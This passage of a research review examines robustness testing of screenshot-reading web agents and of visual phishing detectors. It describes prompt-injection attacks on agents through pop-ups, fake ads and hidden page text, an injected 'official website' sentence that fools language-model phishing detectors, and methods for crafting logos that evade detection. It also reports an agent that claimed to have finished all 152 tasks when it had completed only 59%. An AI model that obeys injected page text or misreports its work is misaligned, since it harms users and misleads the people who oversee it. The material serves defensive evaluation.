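Editing a page's markup can break the page or hide the target. Wang and colleagues therefore reviewed every test step in GUI-Perturbed by hand. They kept a step only if, in all four versions of its page, the target box was correct and centred on the target, the text was realistic, the layout was not extremely unrealistic and the instruction was unambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable but removes pages that editing breaks, so the remaining pages may be simpler than the web as a whole.

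An archive may not behave like the original page either. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) reports that the calls pages' scripts made to browser functions differed by more than 13% between replayed archives and a baseline. This difference matters more for a task with several steps than for a test that ends with one predicted click.

For many desktop programs, testers have only screenshots, so GUI-Perturbed covers only the web. Testers can still reword the instructions that go with a screenshot. *BiGrounder* (2026) paired each of 564 interface elements with its original instruction and three rewordings, which GPT-4o wrote and people checked. It then compared the share of elements a model found with at least one wording to the share it found with all four.

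### GUI-Perturbed

Wang and colleagues took their pages from Mind2Web's archives, in a format called MHTML that stores a page and its images in one file. Each of the 390 steps has a page and a target element, such as a button or a text field. Playwright rendered every page in four versions:

- the original page;
- the page at 70% zoom;
- the page with each font at 80% of its size, but no smaller than 11 pixels;
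- the page with a random visual theme and shuffled buttons.

Each version came with a direct instruction, which names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational instruction, which gives the target's position relative to a neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). That makes 390 × 4 × 2 = 3,120 test items. The researchers ran each model on them with and without written reasoning before the answer.

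UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a lot of extra training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further training that rewards clicks on the right element. Because the three models share an architecture, differences between them should come from training, but other model families might behave differently. The table shows how often each model clicked inside the target, averaged over the runs with and without reasoning.

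| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points on the original pages, so the study's largest effect required no change to the page. A tester with a stored screenshot could have written the same instructions by hand, but the markup let the researchers' software find each target's neighbours automatically.

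UI-TARS did better than the model it came from on direct instructions but worse on relational ones. Its extra training may have taught it to match names but weakened its spatial reasoning. GTA1's further training more than made up the loss. Written reasoning also helped UI-TARS, narrowing the gap between its direct and relational scores from 63 points to 49. There is no human score for comparison, so some of the drop from direct to relational scores may come from instructions that people would also find awkward. But the reviewers rejected ambiguous instructions, and awkward wording seems unlikely to account for a 56-point drop.

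The 70% zoom lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, a statistically significant drop in 9 of 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where elements appear at a fixed scale. They saw models click where the target had been before the zoom, but don't say how often. Smaller targets could also explain the result. A button of 100 by 40 pixels becomes 70 by 28, about half the area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss.

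### Small net changes and many flips

The style and text-size changes had little net effect on accuracy. Only one of the 12 style comparisons was significant, and none of the text-size comparisons were. The text-size change was fairly mild, because the 11-pixel minimum let a 12-pixel font shrink by only one pixel.

A small change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 steps right on the original pages. After a redesign, it gets 12 of those wrong, but gets right 10 that it had previously missed. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, yet 22 of its 100 outcomes have changed. Wang and colleagues call this share the flip rate:

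flip rate = (right → wrong + wrong → right) ÷ all steps

net fall = (right → wrong − wrong → right) ÷ all steps

Each row of the next table covers 4,680 pairs of outcomes from 390 steps, each run on three models with two kinds of instruction, both with and without reasoning.

| Change | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Flip rate | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
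| Style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

The new styles changed almost as many outcomes as the zoom did, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. After a redesign, an agent could start failing at a step someone relies on it for, even if the model's average score stays the same.

The style change may still do some harm overall. If it were equally likely to help or hurt, a split as uneven as 378 to 320 would occur only about 3% of the time. However, that calculation treats the outcomes as independent, although they come from the same 390 steps and three related models.

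A model that answers with some randomness can give different answers to the same screenshot, so a flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs on unchanged pages. The researchers' tables don't include this baseline, but they list two sets of results for the untrained version of UI-TARS. With the same zoom and direct instructions, the flip rates were 13.1% and 11.8%, which suggests that results varied somewhat between runs.

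The instruction may sometimes have changed along with the page. In the published procedure, the software edits the page before it picks the target's nearest neighbour for the relational instruction, so it could pick a different neighbour after the buttons move. Some style comparisons would then test two changes at once, which might partly explain why relational instructions had about twice the flip rate of direct ones.

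### Training on altered pages

Wang and colleagues also tried training UI-TARS on altered pages. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total, instead of all the model's weights. The training sets had either 6,500 or about 25,000 examples. One of the larger sets came from existing collections of interfaces instead of the altered pages.

None of this helped. Average accuracy on the original pages was 63.3% before training and 61.4% to 63.1% afterwards, and the 70% zoom still lowered the trained models' accuracy by 5 to 6 points. The researchers report that more data made the results worse, but repetition may have done more harm than the additional examples. The lowest score came from a model that went through the 25,000 examples three times, while one that went through them once scored 62.9%.

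The researchers tested only one LoRA setting on one model, and they don't claim that training can't solve the problem. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) found that training on varied pages did help. They built six versions of three websites, based on different eras of web design, and kept the tasks the same. Training on all six versions raised Qwen-3 4B's success rate from 20% to 38%. In a separate test, training on five versions raised its success rate on the unseen sixth from 23% to 30%, while training on only the oldest version lowered it to 13%.

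Training on all six versions wasn't enough by itself. The model's success rate fell slightly, to 18.5%, when it learned only to copy a stronger agent's actions, but rose substantially when it also learned from that agent's written reasoning, plans and notes. LoRA also performed much worse than training all the weights. These results suggest that the training method was at least partly responsible for the failure with UI-TARS. But Ishmam and Marino trained agents that read the accessibility tree, so their success doesn't show that the same approach would make a model better at finding buttons in screenshots.

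### The same item with a different appearance

GUI-Perturbed has a correct answer for every step. When an agent chooses among several suitable products, there may be no correct answer, but a tester can still measure whether appearance affects the choice. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Visual Attribute Factors (VAF).

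In one study, researchers saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and chose the first item on each. They used CSS to change that item's colours, fonts, size, sharpness or position without changing its text or function, and removed variants that broke the page. Four agents scrolled through the pages and clicked an item, with 50 trials for each of 48 variants. The researchers got the item's position from the HTML, so they could tell whether the agent had clicked it.

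Size, background colour and position had large effects. Making the item one and a half times as large raised Qwen3-VL-8B's click rate from 32% to 68%. GLM-4.1v-9B's click rate fell from 28% to 3% when the item came last. Blurring the whole item, including its text, usually reduced clicks much more than blurring only its photo.

Yu and colleagues conclude that fonts have only a minor effect. That is true on average, but individual agents reacted strongly, and as with the flips, large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Font changes produced all five of UI-TARS's highest click rates. A comic-style font lowered Qwen3-VL's rate from 32% to 9%, while the Merriweather font raised GLM's from 28% to 64%.

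Moving an item can also change its meaning, even if its description stays the same. People often assume that the first search result is the most relevant and that an item in a sidebar is an ad. An agent that ignores a sidebar item may be assuming it is an ad, rather than making an error.

### Whole tasks on editable sites

An archived page is enough to test one click, but testing a whole task requires a working site. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a map and a shop, whose appearance and content testers can change through a settings file. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The average success rate of one agent, Kimi-VL, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version of the apps, so testing on a single version could have been very misleading.

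Changing one factor at a time can miss how factors interact. A higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS in these apps, but combining it with a dark theme made the agent do significantly worse.

Working sites can also keep labels valid by recording events. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses mock sites that record events such as "two guests selected". The hotel site can display its guest counter as a pop-up, a stepper, a drop-down list or a row of buttons, and all four record the same event. A test can therefore replace the control without changing the instruction or the definition of success. Testers can also use the record to detect false reports of success. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed only 59% of them.

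Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published separate results for the altered controls, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how much a control's design matters. Replacing even one control also changes the DOM, the number of actions and the positions of elements, so a lower score wouldn't show which change caused it.

### Attacks placed in simulated sites

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, used six working simulated sites, including a shop, a forum and a software-development platform, to test attacks. Two of the six attacks are in the user's instructions, and the other four are in the page: pop-ups, deceptive ads, confusing warnings, and instructions hidden in plausible interface text. Nine models each attempted the benchmark's 330 tasks once, for 2,970 runs.

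The agents received a screenshot with numbered elements and a list of those elements. For five of the nine models, the table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was fully achieved. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so one run changes it by 3.3 percentage points.

| Attack in the page | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.5V | UI-TARS-1.5 | Aguvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 97% | 93% | 97% | 80% | 77% |
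| Deceptive ad | 67% | 47% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
| Confusing warning | 30% | 23% | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| Injected text | 37% | 23% | 17% | 20% | 0% |

In the study's text, the 80% and 77% for UI-TARS and Aguvis are results for ads, but its table lists them under pop-ups. According to the table, both models resisted the ads almost completely.

Because the sites work, the researchers could follow an attack beyond the first click. Aguvis initially followed the injected text in 53% of runs but never completed the harmful action. A test on one stored screenshot would not have shown that difference. The result doesn't prove that Aguvis recognised the danger, since a weak agent may be unable to finish what the attacker wants.

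Ying and colleagues also tested three agents on live websites. They couldn't edit those sites, so they tried only the two attacks in the user's instructions. They conclude that the threats in their benchmark carry over to real sites, but the live tests provide no evidence about the pop-ups or ads.

### Ordinary variation and worst-case attacks

Suppose an agent clicks the right button on 95 of 100 versions of a page. It will work 95% of the time for users who encounter those versions at random. An attacker who can choose the version will use one of the other five, and the agent will fail every time. If s(T) is the agent's success rate after edit T, then

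ordinary performance = average of s(T) over the edits that users are likely to encounter

worst-case performance = lowest s(T) over the edits that the attacker can make

GUI-Perturbed, VAF and most of the OpenApps variations measure average performance, which still depends on the edits chosen. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that such tests mostly use artificial or temporary changes and leave out lasting differences between users' personalised apps.

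Testers can rarely try every edit an attacker could make, so in a worst-case test they search for the most damaging one and may miss it. SecureWebArena's attacks are malicious, but they come from fixed templates rather than a search against each agent. Its results could therefore be too optimistic, as SnapGuard's were until the attackers adapted.

Testers can make both ordinary and worst-case changes to either markup or pixels. For example, blur is an ordinary change to pixels, and a pop-up that an attacker keeps revising until it works is a worst-case change to markup. In the table, "labels" means whatever the tester uses to decide whether an answer is right.

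| Test | Access the tester needs | Possible changes | Do the labels stay valid? | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, noise or lower resolution | A screenshot | The quality of the whole picture | Yes, while the target remains recognisable | The model tolerates that loss of quality |
| Optimised pixel perturbation | A screenshot, and the weights of the model or a substitute | Small changes within a budget | Yes, if people can still recognise the target | This search found no working perturbation within the budget |
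| Pasted alert or banner | A screenshot | New visible content, but no automatic change of layout | Only if the tester accounts for anything moved or covered | The model made the right choice in that picture |
| Reworded instruction | A screenshot and the target's position | The wording only | Yes, if the new wording still identifies one element | The model understands those wordings |
| Edited archived page | The page's markup and a browser | Layout, zoom, style and text | After the software recalculates the target's position and someone checks it | The model finds the target in those versions of the page |
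| Altered working site | The site's code or settings | Controls, content and design throughout a task | Yes, if success depends on what the site records | The agent completes the task in those versions of the site |
| Fixed attack in a simulated site | The site's code | Pop-ups, ads and injected text | The tester also needs a definition of harm | The agent resists those particular attacks |
| Adaptive attack in a simulated site | The site's code and repeated trials on the agent | Any edit that the threat model allows | The tester also needs a definition of harm | This search found no working attack within its limits |

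## Do real attackers make the changes that researchers test?

Researchers can use phishing pages to check whether real attackers search for the most damaging edit, as worst-case tests assume. Phishers control their whole page, and researchers have collected millions of examples. Many of the pages that get past visual detectors do so for simple reasons, such as the detector's brand list being outdated or the page having no login form. Some have logos that differ just enough to avoid a match, but there is no proof that phishers intended this.

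### How a detector recognises an imitation

A logo-based detector such as Phishpedia finds the logo in a screenshot of the page, crops it, and uses a neural network to measure its similarity to known brands' logos. If s is the highest similarity and θ is the detector's threshold, it raises an alarm when

s ≥ θ, and the page's address doesn't belong to the matching brand

Suppose the threshold is 0.83 and a fake PayPal page scores 0.90. The detector checks the address, finds that it isn't PayPal's, and raises an alarm. If a change to the logo lowers the score to 0.80, the detector treats the brand as unknown and lets the page through without checking the address.

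PhishIntention adds text recognition, which helps with logos made of words, and checks the HTML and the screenshot for a form that asks for a password or similar details. DynaPhish extends PhishIntention with a Google search for brands missing from its list. PhishZoo, an older system, looks for logos in the whole screenshot and takes keywords from the address and the HTML.

Some detectors compare whole screenshots instead of isolating the logo. VisualPhishNet uses a neural network to compare the page with stored screenshots of brands' sites. EMD, named after the earth mover's distance, calculates how much one picture's colours would have to be rearranged to match another's.

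### Seven detectors and 451,514 phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested these six systems and Involution, a general image model they used to compare logos. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of them. The researchers grouped similar screenshots, removed error pages and took at most 1,000 pages from each group, which left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They measured false alarms on 2,500 archived snapshots of 100 popular sites.

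In the table, "known brands" are the 110 brands that appear both in the phishing pages and on the detectors' list. DynaPhish's searches were slow and expensive, so it was tested on only 4,190 pages, one from each group, and used an older brand list.

| Detector | Caught, known brands | Caught, all brands | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88% | 70% | 16% |
| Involution | 85% | 67% | 4% |
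| PhishIntention | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| VisualPhishNet | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| EMD | 31% | 30% | 26% |
| DynaPhish | – | 22% | 0% |

All seven detectors did worse than in their developers' own tests, and Ji and colleagues report an overall drop of 20.7%. PhishZoo's apparent success is no evidence that it works, because it also flagged nearly every harmless page.

Much of the fall occurred because detectors can't properly recognise brands that aren't on their lists, not because of evasion. Phishpedia still flagged about 31% of the pages that imitated unlisted brands, presumably because it wrongly matched their logos to those of listed brands.

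Brands also change their logos. When the researchers added 103 logo images to a list of 3,064, Phishpedia's detection rate for known brands rose from 74% to 88%. Many of the phishers it had missed may simply have copied a brand's current logo.

The detectors' extra checks prevented false alarms but let many phishing pages through. PhishIntention's check found no request for login details on 2,155 of the 4,190 pages in the sample. DynaPhish let 44% of the sample through because the titles of its search results contained words on a "forbidden" list.

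The limit of 1,000 pages per group kept a few very common designs from dominating the results. But because of that limit, these percentages don't show what share of all phishing attacks each detector would stop.

### What the missed pages looked like

Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each detector except DynaPhish. They couldn't isolate the causes for the two whole-screenshot detectors, so the table covers only the other four, with the main categories given as shares of each detector's 1,000 missed pages.

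| What the reviewers found | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishZoo | Involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo nearly identical to the real one | 44.5% | 26.4% | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Outdated logo | 15.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Logo removed | 4.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Logo recoloured | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| New background behind the logo | 2.6% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Logo combined with others | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 11.7% |
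| Text added to the image | 3.6% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 15.3% |

A phisher can remove or recolour a logo without knowing any machine learning. An outdated logo may not even be deliberate, since a phisher who reuses old files will have one.

Nearly identical logos are the most likely to contain optimised attacks, but many pages with such logos escaped detection for other reasons. PhishIntention located the logo correctly on 377 of these pages, but only 28 remained after the researchers excluded those that had failed another check, such as the one for a login form. For Phishpedia, 206 of 245 remained, and 190 of those scored between 0.6 and its threshold of 0.83.

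Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be designing logos to stay below the threshold, but a near-match below the threshold doesn't prove this. The pages at this stage of the analysis were ones the detectors had missed because they scored too low, so low scores are expected, and 0.6 to 0.83 is a wide range. Resizing, compression or a slightly different version of the logo could also lower a score.

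The researchers also compared each logo with a genuine one that they picked themselves. All 206 Phishpedia logos scored below 0.7 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. An exact copy with faint, calculated noise added would usually score higher, although differences in cropping can also lower the score. The same unusual noise pattern on many pages, or successive versions of a logo with steadily falling scores, would be better evidence of optimisation.

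### Logos designed to fool a detector

Researchers had already shown that such logos were possible. In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations* (2023), Lee, Xin and colleagues trained a neural network to add faint noise to a logo until a logo-recognition model no longer matched it to any protected brand. The trained network took about 0.7 seconds per logo.

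The models were set to wrongly match one unfamiliar logo in 1,000. At that setting, the noise worked more than 95% of the time when the attacker had trained against the same model. Noise from the network that transferred best to other models worked at least 42% of the time on every model tested, including a version of Phishpedia's.

Retraining one model on altered logos cut the attack's success from more than 80% to less than 20%. The researchers then trained new attack networks against the retrained models, and success rose again to between 60% and 90%. But they tested isolated logos, so these figures don't show how often a complete phishing page would escape detection.

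LogoMorph, an attack by Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn’t Look Like Anything to Me*, makes larger changes but keeps the logo recognisable. For a logo made of words, it searches 2,556 fonts for one that looks similar to people but scores below the detector's threshold. For a picture, it trains an image generator to minimise

L = L(image) + β × max(0, s − τ)

The first term keeps the picture close to the brand's style. In the second, s is the detector's similarity score, τ is the attacker's target, and β weights this term against the first. If τ is 0.7, a logo that scores 0.9 adds 0.2β to the total, while one that scores 0.65 adds nothing. The researchers start with a very small β so that the generator first learns to draw a convincing logo, then raise it gradually.

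Hao and colleagues put the altered logos on phishing pages and ran all of PhishIntention on them. They tested up to 200 fonts for each of 15 brands. All 200 worked for Bank of America, but only 19% worked for PayPal. Redrawn pictures succeeded 44% to 100% of the time across 11 brands, and at least 72% of the time for nine of them. Logos designed to fool PhishIntention also fooled Phishpedia at least 80% of the time for 17 of 18 brands. The tests used one phishing page per brand, so they cover few page designs.

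Real phishers seem to change fonts much less often. Ji and colleagues' reviewers found a replaced font on at most 0.9% of the pages that any one detector missed, although they could have counted a logo with a very similar substitute font as nearly identical.

### Simple edits against optimised ones

Ji and colleagues also altered logos themselves. They took a login page or home page from each of 110 brands and made 7,113 screenshots with altered logos. Most had visible changes, and 544 had calculated noise. PhishIntention flagged 5.03% of the screenshots as phishing, Phishpedia 13.93% and DynaPhish 19.29%. The researchers treat these low rates as evidence that altering logos defeats the detectors.

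The rates can't show that, because the altered screenshots still had the brands' genuine addresses. A detector that recognised an altered logo would have found that the address matched and correctly raised no alarm. Phishpedia flagged 7% of the unaltered pages in the same test, so altering the logos increased its alarms.

The test with emptied HTML has the same limitation. It combined genuine logos and addresses with blank HTML, so every alarm was false, and the results don't show whether a phisher could evade detection by emptying a page's HTML. False alarms fell from three in 110 pages to two for both PhishIntention and DynaPhish, and from 81 to 24 for PhishZoo. The researchers didn't run this test on Phishpedia.

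A fairer test replaced the genuine addresses with look-alikes such as "faceb00k.com". It covered only PhishIntention and Phishpedia.

| Change to the logo | Caught by PhishIntention | Caught by Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 68% |
| Removed | 1% | 11% |
| Recoloured | 12% | 18% |
| Blurred | 9% | 32% |
| Different font | 13% | 35% |
| Different capitalisation | 11% | 36% |
| Slightly resized or rotated | 21–23% | 61–66% |
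| Noise from Lee and colleagues' method | 20–22% | 53–62% |
| Noise from projected gradient descent | 20% | 58% |

Both detectors missed many pages with unaltered logos. Some look-alike addresses differed from the real ones only in the ending, as in "capitalone.aaa", and the detectors' address check could accept these as genuine. PhishIntention probably missed others because they were home pages without a login form.

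Recolouring the logo hurt the detectors' performance far more than any of the calculated noise did. That gives phishers a good reason to prefer simple edits, but the comparison probably understates how well noise can work. The researchers computed the noise on other models and transferred it to these detectors, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that noise computed on the detectors themselves would work better. The font and capitalisation tests included only some of the brands, so their rates aren't exactly comparable with the others.

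### Do people notice?

An edit that fools a detector is of little use to a phisher if it also alerts the victim. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots to 470 people and asked whether each page was genuine. Half the participants saw real pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw real pages mixed with phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

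The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves, using four visible changes that fooled an HTML-based detector. The others were real phishing pages that had got past a security company's visual detector in July 2022 with tricks such as blurred logos and patterned backgrounds.

| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| New background image | 50% |
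| Password shown as it is typed | 56% |
| Spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Only the pages with spelling mistakes and the real evasive pages were significantly easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. A new background changes far more pixels than a typo, but only three of the 89 comments the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor predictor of what people notice.

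The real evasive pages may have looked more suspicious for reasons other than their evasion tricks. They came from a different collection than the ordinary phishing pages and imitated eight brands rather than 15. Only 9% of the comments on the evasive pages mentioned the logo. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people trying to read their email would probably miss more phishing pages.

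LogoMorph's altered logos also made people more suspicious. In Hao and colleagues' study of 150 people, participants recognised 59% of the altered pages and 45% of ordinary phishing pages. The altered pages therefore deceived people 41% of the time instead of 55%. Even if every altered page got past the detector, the phisher would gain victims only if the detector would otherwise have stopped more than about a quarter of the pages:

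1 − 0.41 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.25

PhishIntention caught 66% of the real pages that imitated known brands, so altering the logo would be worthwhile for a phisher if all the intended victims used PhishIntention. If most of them had no such protection, the phisher would do better with an exact copy of the logo.

### Detectors built on language models

General-purpose models that read both text and images don't need a list of logos. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, November 2025) compared several of them with PhishIntention and Phishpedia on 19,131 phishing pages from January to September 2024. The general-purpose models received each page's address, screenshot and simplified HTML, and could answer "uncertain". The two older detectors used a brand list extended to cover the new pages.

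| System | Phishing caught | Harmless pages flagged | Harmless pages left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 3% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama | 70% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen | 65% | 1% | 31% |
| Phishpedia | 43% | 1% | 0% |
| PhishIntention | 32% | 0.4% | 0% |

Only 46.5% of the phishing pages had both a logo and a login form, so a detector that requires both would miss more than half. The language models could use other clues. GPT-4.1 named the imitated brand correctly from 94% of the full screenshots, 83% of the cropped logos and 68% of the HTML files. Adding the address and HTML to the screenshot lowered its accuracy from 94% to 92%.

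This suggests that removing or recolouring a logo might impair a language model less, but Ji and Kim didn't test this by altering pages. They also used only 243 harmless pages, one per brand. Lee and colleagues say a practical detector should wrongly flag fewer than one page in 1,000, and 243 pages are far too few to check that. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both commercial models.

A detector that follows written instructions also gives phishers a new way to attack, because they can write instructions for it. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoPhishAgent*, tested this on an agent that Amazon uses to check about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week. The agent can read a page's text, inspect its screenshot or individual images, search the web and follow links. It also stores its past investigations, and if it finds enough similar cases, it uses their majority verdict instead of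 running a new investigation.

The agent caught 91% of the 516 phishing pages among 2,765 addresses from social media. About 93% of the pages it flagged were phishing.

For the attack, the researchers used 500 of these addresses and focused on phishing pages hosted by large platforms, such as Google's free website service. They added a sentence to the screenshot stating that the page was the official website of the platform's owner. A simpler detector, which they call MLLM, uses one model to identify the brand in the screenshot and another to compare that brand with the address. If the first model outputs "Google", the brand appears to match the address of a phishing page at sites.google.com.

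| System | Phishing caught, no attack | Phishing caught, attack | Overall accuracy, no attack | Overall accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM | 80% | 52% | 83% | 50% |
| MemoPhishAgent | 90% | 88% | 96% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's resistance to its use of several kinds of evidence. That is plausible, but they designed the sentence to exploit MLLM's two steps, not to fool the agent. An attacker who targeted the agent could also change the page's text so that the agent's other tools returned the same false story.

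For both systems, accuracy fell by more than the share of phishing caught did, which is possible only if the systems also misjudged more of the harmless pages. But the researchers describe adding the sentence only to phishing pages and don't explain the extra errors.

The agent's memory could also make a successful attack last longer. The threat model rules out direct tampering with the memory, but if a phishing page fools the agent, the wrong verdict may count in later votes. Reversing half the verdicts in a test memory reduced the share of phishing caught from 91% to 75%.

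A phisher could easily write instructions into a page. Many site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' survey already do this, though the instructions are mostly not visible on the page.

### What a realistic test should include

The simplest requirement is to run the whole detector on a whole page, with an address that a phisher could use. Ji and colleagues' first test of altered logos used genuine addresses, which made its results misleading. Tests should also include pages that imitate brands missing from the detector's list, pages with recent or outdated logos, and pages with no logo or login form, because these account for many of the real phishing pages that detectors miss.

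Test results also depend on where the pages come from. URLTran, a model that uses only web addresses, detected 98% of the phishing pages in an older collection but 80% in Chen and colleagues' social-media sample. Many of the newer pages used link shorteners or well-known hosting services, so their addresses looked ordinary. A test also needs thousands of harmless pages to measure a low rate of false alarms. If an attack visibly changes a page, researchers should have people judge the edits before assuming that victims would accept them.

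Such a test estimates how well a detector works against current phishing, but not how well it would work if phishers adapted to it. They may be using simple edits because those still work, and fixing a detector's problem with recoloured logos gives them a reason to try something else. *SpacePhish* showed that an attacker can make some detectors much less effective with edits that take little effort, and Montaruli and colleagues' HTML edits became much more effective once the attacker could observe the detector's scores.

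Records of past attacks are also incomplete. They contain only pages that someone reported, and Ji and colleagues' crawler couldn't reach 61% of the reported addresses. A page that fooled both detectors and people might never be reported. The lack of proven cases of optimised logos is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them.

An optimised logo would not be hard for a phisher to use. Phishers supply their own image files and choose the page around them, so they avoid most of the obstacles that a seller faces when attacking a shopping agent. One skilled person could make the logos and sell them to many phishers.

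Worst-case tests should therefore cover every part of a detector that a phisher can influence. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) designed separate attacks on the parts of PhishIntention and DynaPhish that find the logo, recognise the brand and look for a login form. They argue that earlier work left a gap between the detectors' reported and actual robustness. A developer who tested only the brand recogniser could miss attacks that hide the login form.
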